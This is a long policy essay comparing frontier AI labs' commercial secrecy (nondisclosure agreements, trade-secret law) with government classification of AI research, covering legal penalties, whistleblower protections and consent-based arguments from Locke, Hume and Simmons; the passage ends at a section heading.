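# Commercial secrecy at AI labs and state classification: which do researchers accept, and which holds?

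## Two ways of keeping AI research secret

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They keep much of their research secret by having employees sign nondisclosure agreements and by treating unpublished work as company property. In government, an official designates information as classified, only people the state has approved may see it, and the law punishes those who pass it on.

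AI researchers already work under commercial secrecy, but many people expect them to resist if a government classified their work. This seems odd, since either arrangement can forbid the same person to publish the same result. Judging whether researchers would respond differently, and why, requires some idea of what the labs keep secret and how it gets out.

### What a frontier lab keeps secret

The most familiar asset is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has them can run and adapt the model without repeating the research or paying for the training. But weights are a computer file that a thief has to copy, so a lab can keep them in a few places and watch those places. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND, sets out five levels of security. From the second level up, a lab keeps its weights only on servers and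 never on laptops.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to contain. These are unpublished methods for training or running AI models better or more cheaply, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a technique that makes a finished model answer faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these secrets and expresses their value in computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, thanks to better methods, the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

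A method of this sort is held in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides for management and the memories of the people who worked on it. A custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize. Other methods take only a few sentences to explain but can be just as valuable. Participants in RAND's workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and thought that an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could give away an idea of that kind. A lab cannot always limit the risk by telling fewer people, since engineers across the company may need the method to do their jobs. Some methods can also be partly inferred from a company's products. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors know that the approach works, although they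 still have to find out how.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen method helps with every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Rival frontier labs are among the few organizations that do, so a researcher who changes employers may carry a method to one of the places where it is most valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 routes by which methods might leak and had 20 specialists rate them. The specialists judged former employees a feasible route even for the weakest class of adversary, roughly a lone amateur with $1,000 to spend. These ratings are the opinions of a small group, and are evidence of where informed people expect leaks, not of how often leaks happen.

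Labs also hold back results and plans, such as what an unreleased model can do, which approaches failed, and what the company will train next. This information can often be stated in a single sentence, and much of it loses its value on the day of a launch. Keeping it secret may matter more as AI takes over parts of AI research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether labs would release models that can do such research. Half expected labs to keep them for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, including insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

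### Trade secrets and classified information

Most of this material can qualify as a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The company decides what to protect without needing an official's approval. It relies on contracts, limits on access and, after a breach, lawsuits. The law protects only against wrongful taking, so the company has no claim against a rival that works out the same method independently, and a method that becomes public is no longer a trade secret.

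When a government classifies information, it formally designates the information as secret, limits access to approved people, and imposes legal penalties for disclosure. Approval requires a security clearance, which the government grants after an investigation, and people with clearance see only what their jobs require. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists US precedents that might be relevant to AI methods, including the "born secret" doctrine, under which nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it comes into existence, whoever creates it.

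A company can adopt parts of the state's system without a government order. The measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe begin with ordinary office security. Against stronger adversaries, they add codewords and formal compartmentalization, which gives each person access only to the parts of a project that their work requires. At the highest level, they include staff who have clearances or have passed an equivalent check. The two systems therefore differ less in daily routine than in who imposes the restriction and what happens to a person who refuses it.

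### From open publication to confidentiality

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and competitors built on it freely. The first prominent break from this openness came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). OpenAI published a paper about the model but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it gave misuse as the reason, in particular the mass production of deceptive or abusive text. It also quoted its charter's forecast that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It did not list commercial advantage as a reason. OpenAI then released larger and larger versions and published the full model after nine months.

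The next models took a different path. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), from GPT-3 onwards OpenAI and much of the industry kept weights closed and training procedures secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the policy explicit. It gives test scores at length but withholds the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the dataset construction and the training method. The report cites "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. OpenAI said it would show further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing both against the scientific value of openness.

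How much safety influenced OpenAI's decision to close GPT-4 is open to doubt. In a short Stanford eCorner video, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that releasing powerful future models openly would be irresponsible, but that current models were not that capable. On that view, safety was mainly a reason to close later models, and competition was the more immediate reason to close GPT-4.

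In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher told the newspaper, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind acknowledged that it was updating its policies but did not acknowledge the purpose the scientists described. It said that it remained committed to publishing and that the updates were meant to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

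By 2026 confidentiality had become normal. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of Stanford's annual survey of the field, reports that the largest AI companies increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. She also cites a fall in the average score on a transparency index from 58 points to 40. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the new average as 41, still slightly above the 2023 average. The fall may partly reflect changes to the index, because its researchers had made several tests harder and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score.

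In the index, Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies scored zero on information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices fell from 74% to 30%. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which let anyone download their weights, scored only 32 and 26, so a company can give away the model and still withhold much of how it was made. Barnett and Scher attribute the growing secrecy about methods to commercial interests, and suspect that labs protect their methods less carefully than their weights.

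### Acceptance, legitimacy and effectiveness

Arguments about this history often conflate three questions. The first is whether researchers accept a restriction, meaning that the people it binds agree to it willingly rather than obey out of fear. The second is whether the restriction is legitimate, meaning that whoever imposes it has the right to do so. Legitimacy also matters to people outside the lab, who live with the consequences but never agreed to the restriction. The third is whether the restriction is effective, meaning that the information stays secret long enough to serve the purpose of hiding it. Secrecy can fail through leaks, theft or independent discovery.

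Researchers may stay at a lab whose secrecy rules are unfair, and a secret may leak even when the staff believe in keeping it. GPT-2 is a small example of how acceptance inside a company can coexist with objections outside it. The people who signed the announcement, including Sutskever, accepted the decision to withhold the model and defended it in public, although they added that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the decision "rankled many in the AI community". Critics outside the company objected that the lab had made its results impossible to check.

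After six months, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. That August, two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modeling, also replicated it. The published paper and some computing power were enough to do this without help from a disloyal employee.

OpenAI had expected this. It said it wanted to limit who could reproduce the model at first and to allow time for discussion. It had some success, since after six months nobody had publicly released a full-size model. A delay of some months may be enough for a publication policy, but it would be a poor result for a government that wanted to keep a method from a foreign military.

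### Two answers to the puzzle

Researchers' attitudes to military work are only suggestive evidence of their attitudes to classification. DeepMind shows why people expect researchers to treat the state differently from a company. The lab's restrictions on publication have caused friction with its researchers, and some have left in response, but Fortune (2026) reported "an employee revolt" over its defense work. However, a researcher who refuses to help build weapons might still willingly hold a clearance for work that protects the public.

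If researchers do accept corporate secrecy more readily than classification, one argument is that they have good reason to, because corporate secrecy is a more legitimate substitute for state control. A lab employee chose the job, agreed to its terms and can resign. Several labs compete, so no single authority decides what the whole field may say. A classification order could reach people who never agreed to secrecy. If some methods are too dangerous to publish, as Barnett and Scher believe some may be, company secrecy would keep them out of circulation without a censor.

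This answer is weak because it relies on the consent of employees alone. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article on discrimination by automated systems, argues that proprietary algorithms are hard for outsiders to scrutinize. She adds that whistleblowers in the technology industry risk liability for breaking their nondisclosure agreements. Sutskever himself granted that openness prevents power from being concentrated in the hands of those who build AI. Even the employees' consent can become outdated. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab."

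On the rival view, corporate secrecy is mainly fragile, and researchers tolerate it partly because it binds them so loosely. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki, which tracks staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left; by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Of those who left in the preceding 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures are not evidence that anyone disclosed anything. The staff Nolan interviewed blamed the departures on cash offers, rivals' shares and low morale. But Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions, in which case rules meant to keep methods inside the company also helped to push out people who knew them.

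Both answers depend on researchers being able to leave. That freedom makes their agreement to secrecy look voluntary, but it also puts what they know within a competitor's reach. How much this exposure matters depends on how long the secret has to last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. Loose secrecy may be enough for a company that only needs to stay ahead until its next release, but it is much harder to defend as a substitute for state control when a method has to stay secret for a decade.

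## What lab employees and cleared employees each agree to

A researcher at a frontier lab and an engineer with a security clearance both sign a secrecy agreement that continues after they leave the job, with no fixed end date. The agreements differ more in the possible consequences of a breach, who may check whether the secrecy is justified, and how far the duty extends to people who never signed.

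### The contract with the company

New employees at technology companies sign broadly similar confidentiality and invention-assignment agreements, usually by their first day of work. The confidentiality terms forbid them to disclose the company's nonpublic information or use it for anything except the job. The terms normally cover more than trade secrets, so an internal plan or a failed experiment can be confidential even if a court would not call it a trade secret. The duty typically lasts until the information becomes public by some other route. Under the assignment terms, the company owns what employees invent in the course of their work. A researcher who finds a better training method therefore has no right to publish it or take it elsewhere.

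California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, limits these contracts. Employees there keep inventions they make entirely in their own time and without the company's equipment or secrets, unless the invention relates to the company's business, so an AI researcher at an AI company keeps very little. The state's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements, which temporarily bar departing employees from working for a rival, matters far more. A researcher can resign from one lab and join a competitor the next day, as long as they don't take the former employer's files or secrets. But researchers inevitably take what they have learned with them, and the contracts do not settle how much of that is general expertise rather than a company secret.

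Breaking such an agreement is not in itself a crime. The company can dismiss the employee, sue for damages and ask a court to order the employee to stay silent.

### Trade-secret law

A contract claim is of little use against a rival company that receives a stolen method but never signed a contract. Federal trade-secret law covers that case. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let trade-secret owners sue in federal court.

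The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title defines the crimes of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Both cover anyone who knowingly steals, copies, transmits or receives a trade secret without authorization, or who attempts or conspires to do so. To convict someone of economic espionage under section 1831, a prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government or its agent. An individual convicted of economic espionage faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million, ten times the limit before 2013. The maximum fine for an organization is $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organization avoided by stealing the secret.

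Section 1832 covers more ordinary theft, in which a secret goes to a competitor or a new venture. The prosecutor must show that the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, and that the defendant meant to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner. The defendant must also have intended to harm the owner or known that harm would result. The maximum prison term is ten years. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under both sections.

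These elements make some leaks hard to prosecute as trade secret crimes. If an employee gave a training method to a newspaper out of conviction and for no money, a prosecutor might struggle to prove that the employee meant anyone to gain economically, and section 1831 would not apply unless a foreign government was involved. The company could still sue, and prosecutors have other statutes to choose from. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that a defendant accused of stealing trade secrets can often also be charged with computer fraud or wire fraud. One accused of economic espionage may also be charged with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and, occasionally, under the general espionage statutes.

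In a civil case, the owner of a trade secret can recover its losses and the other side's gains. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of property without first notifying the other side, with a hearing within seven days. xAI, for example, has sued a former engineer.

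The statute also protects the departing employee. According to the U.S. Code, a court may not issue an injunction that prevents a person from taking a job. The court can set conditions on the new job, but only on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The injunction also may not conflict with a state law that protects people's right to practice their trade, so California's rule on non-competes still applies. Congress thus accepted that employees would carry knowledge from one rival to another.

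### The contract with the state

People must sign the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) before they can see classified information. When the government revised the form in 2013, nearly five million people held clearances and had to sign it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. Signers affirm that unauthorized disclosure "could cause damage or irreparable injury to the United States". For the officials who brief new signers, the government also publishes a *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, which contains the text of the relevant laws and answers to questions about the form.

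Cleared employees who sign *Standard Form 312* promise never to disclose classified information to anyone without authorization. The promise covers marked and unmarked documents as well as conversations, and signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask before disclosing it. They also assign to the government any money they earn from an unauthorized disclosure. These duties apply for as long as the signer has access "and at all times thereafter", unless an authorized official grants a written release.

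Some cleared employees must submit their manuscripts to the government for prepublication review. Standard Form 312 does not itself require this. The duty comes from further agreements that people sign to see certain intelligence material or to join an agency such as the CIA. It lasts for life and can cover novels, op-eds and academic papers if they touch on the work.

The Supreme Court showed how strong these agreements are in Snepp v. United States (1980). Frank Snepp had promised, on joining the CIA in 1968, to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American evacuation of Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The Court still held, by six votes to three and without hearing oral argument, that Snepp had breached a duty of trust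 and must surrender everything the book had earned. The dissenters objected that neither the contract nor any statute provided for this remedy. The ruling still stands, and a federal appeals court relied on it in 2021 to reject five former officials' challenge to the review system.

A lab would find it hard to win a comparable judgment. If a former employee's memoir contained no confidential information, the company would have no trade secret to protect and probably no loss to claim. Snepp lost the earnings from his book because he skipped the review, regardless of what the book contained.

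### Prison for disclosure

Criminal laws back the state's contract, and they require less proof of a bad motive than trade-secret law does. The Espionage Act of 1917 predates the modern classification system, and its main provisions do not use the word "classified". It protects information "relating to the national defense", a phrase the Supreme Court has read broadly. Under section 793, a person who willfully gives such information to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison for each offense. If the information is not in a document or other object, the prosecutor must also show that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It is no defense that the person took no money or wanted to inform the public. Passing defense information to a foreign government, with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United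 States or help a foreign nation, is a separate crime under section 794, punishable by up to life imprisonment or, in some cases, death.

An ordinary leak of defense information carries the same ten-year maximum sentence as an ordinary trade-secret theft. A lab employee who gave a training method to a newspaper for no money might not violate section 1832, but a cleared employee who gave it defense information for no money would violate section 793.

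Nuclear information has its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act. It created Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information to which the born-secret doctrine applies. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If they only had reason to believe it would do so, the maximum is ten years. But a current or former government employee or contractor who knowingly discloses it to an unauthorized person, without intending or expecting either result, faces a fine of at most $12,500 under the provision written for that case.

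Prosecutors use these laws sparingly, partly because a public trial can reveal more of the secret. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter in Arvin Quist's history of US security classification, gives the example of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra scandal, against whom prosecutors dropped some charges because their evidence was classified. Prosecutions over Restricted Data are rarer still, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to constrain dangerous AI. When the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for passing documents to Israel, some of them containing nuclear weapons data, it charged him with espionage rather than a violation of the Atomic Energy Act. For most people with clearances, the likelier punishment is losing the clearance and with it the job.

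The law gives trade-secret owners some help with a similar problem. A court must take steps to keep the secret confidential during a prosecution, and it may not order disclosure until the owner has had a chance to object under seal.

### Which AI research the government could classify today

Under the president's classification rules, Executive Order 13526, an official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans or scientific matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and it excludes basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

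Most of a frontier lab's research fails the ownership test for classification. If OpenAI pays its own staff to find a better training method, the government does not own the result. If the Defense Department pays for the work, it can classify the result, and the researchers will need clearances. When a lab warns an agency about a danger, the agency can classify its own assessment, but this does not give it control over the lab's original finding.

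The Espionage Act does not clearly cover private research. In United States v. Heine (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had gathered information about American aircraft production for Germany. He had used newspapers, magazines and correspondence, and the armed forces had never tried to withhold what he sent. The case leaves open whether the Act covers a method that a company guards closely, but it gives little support for treating all valuable private research as defense information.

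The born-secret rule applies to private research, but only on nuclear matters. If a lab's model derived an unpublished detail of nuclear weapon design, the lab could be holding Restricted Data, even if nobody there had ever had a clearance. A general method for training models would not qualify just because someone might later use a model to design a weapon.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can silence an inventor with whom it has had no previous dealings, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. If a defense agency decides that publishing the application would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. The order lasts for a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An applicant who violates it can face two years in prison and lose the patent claim. Applicants can seek compensation for losses the order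 causes. About 6,000 orders were in force at the end of the 2022 fiscal year, many of them renewals. A lab that keeps its most valuable methods as trade secrets files no patent applications for them, so the act does not cover them. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) thought that the Patent Office might already have issued a few orders on AI, but expected such orders to play a limited role.

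Fischer and colleagues ranked ten tools by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for national security purposes. They placed export controls near the top and a born-secret rule for AI last, calling it "very unlikely" without a substantial rise in security concerns. They wrote that many lawyers would consider such a rule unconstitutional and that researchers used to open publication would probably resist it. They also doubted that many researchers would join a voluntary scheme for sending draft papers to the government.

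Concern has since risen a great deal, and so far the government has mostly used tools that do not require classification. On June 12, 2026, it made Anthropic shut off access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, cites Agence France-Presse as saying this was the first time the government had used export controls to withdraw a frontier model. Selected American partners later regained access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The order restricted who could use the models but did not classify Anthropic's research.

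Officials also have influence that no statute clearly describes. The White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector". Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...* that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". When the administration wanted labs to stop some cryptography research, it asked them to pause. A company can, at least formally, refuse such a request,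 and the request creates no criminal liability for a researcher who talks.

### Forbidding publication by people who signed nothing

Congress could write a broader law, but the First Amendment would limit it. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, whose opinion is the usual source of the test for such orders, would have allowed one only where publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

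The government met that standard once, for a few months in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Howard Morland, who held no clearance, had written the article from unclassified sources and interviews. The government argued that it contained Restricted Data regardless of how Morland had arrived at it. In March, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much of the same information. The government then abandoned the case, and the magazine published the article.

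No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful. Mark and Scher call this the only case in which a court has directly addressed the born-secret rule, and the ruling does not bind other courts. The judge accepted the government's account of the danger, but his order could not reach everyone who could piece together the same facts, which is a reason to doubt how well such orders work.

Snepp and *The Progressive* show how much a signature matters to the government's legal position. The government could take all of Snepp's earnings from a book with no proven secrets in it because he had agreed to review. Morland had agreed to nothing, so the government had to argue that the country's survival was at stake. Whether signing such an agreement amounts to meaningful consent is a separate, moral question.

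Mark and Scher argue that the Atomic Energy Act could serve as a precedent for classifying AI research. The act already covers work outside government, including academic work, and needs no official to decide in advance that a given result is secret. In 1954 Congress loosened the act to let companies use nuclear information to build power plants, and to allow declassification where it would not create "undue risk". An AI law on this model would define dangerous categories of research, have an agency administer them, and allow the release of results that proved safe.

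They say no agency has this authority today. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to be explicit when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic or political importance, and classifying AI research would surely qualify. They don't think the Defense Production Act provides that authority either, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to restrict what companies may publish. They also want Congress to exempt the new system from ordinary rulemaking. Approval to collect information from companies can by itself take up to 208 days, a long time in such a fast-moving field.

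On free speech, they distinguish model weights from algorithms. They start from Bernstein, a series of 1990s rulings that treated an academic's encryption source code as protected speech. People read, discuss and teach training algorithms, so courts would probably protect those too, though perhaps less strongly when a company owns them. Weights are instructions to a machine and would probably receive no protection. If they are right, the Constitution protects algorithms more than weights, and algorithmic secrets are also harder for a lab to contain.

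A classification scheme would then have to satisfy the test for prior restraints. Mark and Scher acknowledge that judges in the nuclear cases had direct evidence of what the weapons could do, and that AI had no comparable demonstration in 2025. A specific result, such as a practical attack on a widely used cipher, would meet the test more easily than a general training method whose danger depends on what someone later builds with it.

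The nuclear precedent is a weaker guide to whether secrecy would work. A country that learned how a bomb functions still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments could watch for the plants that make them. Mark and Scher recognize that AI has lower physical barriers and that people can start developing it on personal computers. They also suggest that secrecy may have only indirectly helped keep the number of nuclear states small. The Atomic Energy Act gives Congress a reasonably good model for drafting legislation, but little evidence that classification alone would keep an AI method from spreading.

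### The terms side by side

Someone who objects to a company's secrecy has a better chance of an independent hearing than someone who objects to the state's. To win a trade-secret case, the company must persuade a judge or jury that the information meets the legal definition of a trade secret. In disputes over classified records, the agency submits a sworn statement about the harm disclosure would cause, and courts usually defer to it. According to Quist's chapter, as of 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld a ruling that rejected an agency's classification claim on its merits. The chapter describes a 1995 decision against the FBI as unique. People with clearances can challenge a classification internally and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, which companies seldom offer. Courts will not normally second-guess a decision to revoke a clearance.

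The table sets out the main terms. The fines and prison terms are maximums for individuals.

| Source of the duty | Whom it binds | How long | Penalty | Right to leave | Who reviews the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company confidentiality agreement | Employees and contractors who sign | Usually until the information is public | Dismissal, damages, court order | Free to resign; rivals may hire at once in California, but a non-compete can delay this elsewhere | The company, then a court if it sues |
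| Trade-secret statutes | Anyone who wrongfully takes or receives the secret | As long as it remains a trade secret | 10 years for theft; 15 years and $5 million for economic espionage; up to triple damages in civil cases | Courts may not bar a new job | Judge or jury |
| Standard Form 312 and review agreements | People who sign for access | For life, unless released | Loss of clearance and job; surrender of earnings | Free to resign, but the duties continue | The agency, with an internal appeal; courts defer |
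| Espionage Act | Anyone who discloses defense information | As long as the government protects it | 10 years for a leak; life or death for aiding a foreign government | Resigning changes nothing | Judge or jury, with deference on the harm |
| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone, including independent researchers | Until the government declassifies it | Life with intent to harm; 10 years with reason to expect harm | No job or contract to resign from | Energy Department; courts rarely |
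| Invention secrecy order | The patent applicant and others who receive notice | One year, renewable without limit | 2 years and $10,000; loss of the patent claim | Withdrawing the application does not lift the order | The defense agency, with an appeal to the Commerce Department |

Lab employees and most cleared employees can resign, but their obligations afterward differ. A lab researcher who changes employers can stay in the same field and use much of what they learned. A former intelligence officer can also take a new job, but must keep submitting manuscripts to the old employer for review. A born-secret rule for AI would bind even people who had never worked for a lab or an agency, and they could avoid it only by staying away from the subject.

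### What an insider may report

Both systems allow some disclosure, but trade-secret law has the broader exception. Under section 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The law firm Troutman quotes the provision's purpose as ensuring that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers" by threatening a trade-secret suit.

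Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither can still sue an employee who never received notice, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees. Grimes, in *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, describes a dismissed manager who had kept company secrets and passed some of them to her own lawyer. The court found that the immunity covered her disclosure to the lawyer.

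The immunity in section 1833(b) requires a suspected violation of law, and an AI lab can take a serious risk without breaking one. The section also doesn't mention contract law, so an employer could argue that it can still sue over the nondisclosure agreement. Nor does the immunity cover disclosures to journalists or the public. Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower whom Katyal discusses, told newspapers about the harvesting of Facebook profiles and prompted several federal inquiries. Section 1833(b) would not protect an American lab employee who went to newspapers in the same way.

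California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers that don't involve illegal conduct. It covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer of frontier models may not forbid them to report, or punish them for reporting, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other employees, such as an engineer who notices a danger while working on making models faster, have to rely on California's general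 whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report substantial dangers to public safety or security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and employees could not sign these rights away. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

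An insider with classified information has to choose the recipient more carefully. The 2013 revision of Standard Form 312 added a paragraph stating that the agreement does not override employees' rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or to an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct within an agency. An intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" normally takes it first to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The employee can then approach the congressional intelligence committees, but must follow the agency's instructions on how to do so securely. The law forbids retaliation, though the executive branch handles most of the enforcement. If an employee goes to the press instead, courts do not accept the public interest as a defense to an Espionage Act charge.

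If the government classified a lab's research, employees would lose some of the ways they can now report concerns. The trade-secret immunity covers only trade-secret claims, so it would not protect them from prosecution for disclosing defense information. A report to California's attorney general, which SB 53 now protects, could become a crime if nobody in that office had clearance to receive it.

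## Does signing a contract make secrecy more legitimate than a state order?

A researcher who promises to keep her employer's methods secret limits her own freedom in return for a job, whereas an official who orders her to keep a discovery secret limits it for her. The argument that corporate secrecy is more legitimate starts from this difference. Political philosophers have debated this difference for more than three centuries, mostly while asking why anyone has to obey the law.

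### The argument from consent

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) is the classic statement of the view that people are by nature "free, equal, and independent" and that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Locke also held that people must keep the promises they make for themselves, but that a father's promise cannot bind his son.

Applied to secrecy, the argument is that people start out free to tell others what they have discovered, and can choose to give up part of that freedom. A lab researcher did so when she signed her contract, but someone whom the state orders to stay silent may never have agreed to it. The lab's right to the researcher's silence therefore comes from her consent, while the state's right needs another basis.

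The answer depends largely on what counts as consent. *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons 1979) defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the consenter may act. The consenter also takes on an obligation not to interfere. Consent must be given knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily, so a signature under threat of violence does not count.

Simmons also distinguishes the act of consenting from the attitude of approval. A citizen who approves of the government has not thereby agreed to anything, and someone who signs a contract is still bound by it after coming to hate its terms. If he is right, researchers don't take on a duty to keep a lab's secrets by believing in its mission, or lose any duty they have to keep the state's secrets by disliking the state.

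Labs also change their rules after people have joined, usually without asking for a new signature. In Simmons's example of agreement by silence, the chairman at a board meeting proposes moving next week's meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, and the members who say nothing have agreed. Their silence counts as agreement because they knew he was asking, knew how to object and by when, and could object easily and without serious loss. Simmons adds that it would not count if the only way to object were to resign and forfeit company benefits.

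If a researcher can object to her lab's new, tighter publication rules only by leaving, and leaving means losing shares she has not yet fully earned, her staying is not agreement to those rules. The lab can reply that her original contract already let it decide what to publish, which is generally true. So the lab's claim depends mainly on that contract, and only weakly on her staying.

### Hume's objection

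The best-known attack on Locke's theory comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he calls consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government can have, but says hardly any government has ever had it. He argues that a poor worker no more consents to his government by not emigrating than a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, when he would drown if he left. The truest tacit consent Hume could find was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

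A new employee at a frontier lab is much more like Hume's foreigner, who knows a country's laws before settling there, than his sleeper, who is carried aboard a ship and can't leave without drowning. She can read the terms before she joins, and she often has other offers. Hume's objection therefore seriously weakens consent as a reason for obeying the state, but only slightly weakens it as a reason for keeping an employment contract.

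Hume's second argument is a bigger problem for defenders of contracts. He argues that people must keep promises because trade and cooperation would have no security if they didn't. But they must obey magistrates for much the same reason, since society could not survive otherwise. "We gain nothing by resolving the one into the other," he concludes. On this view, a promise is no more basic a source of authority than an order, and each has authority only if it is useful to society.

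A defender of consent can accept all this and still distinguish a contract from a state order. The general usefulness of promising explains why promises bind, but the researcher's signature also establishes that she in particular has a duty, to whom she owes it, and roughly what it covers. The general usefulness of government establishes none of this for an agency that wants to silence a particular researcher. This reply works, but if promises bind because the practice benefits everyone, a promise of secrecy that endangers everyone has lost much of its support.

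### How an order could bind someone who never agreed

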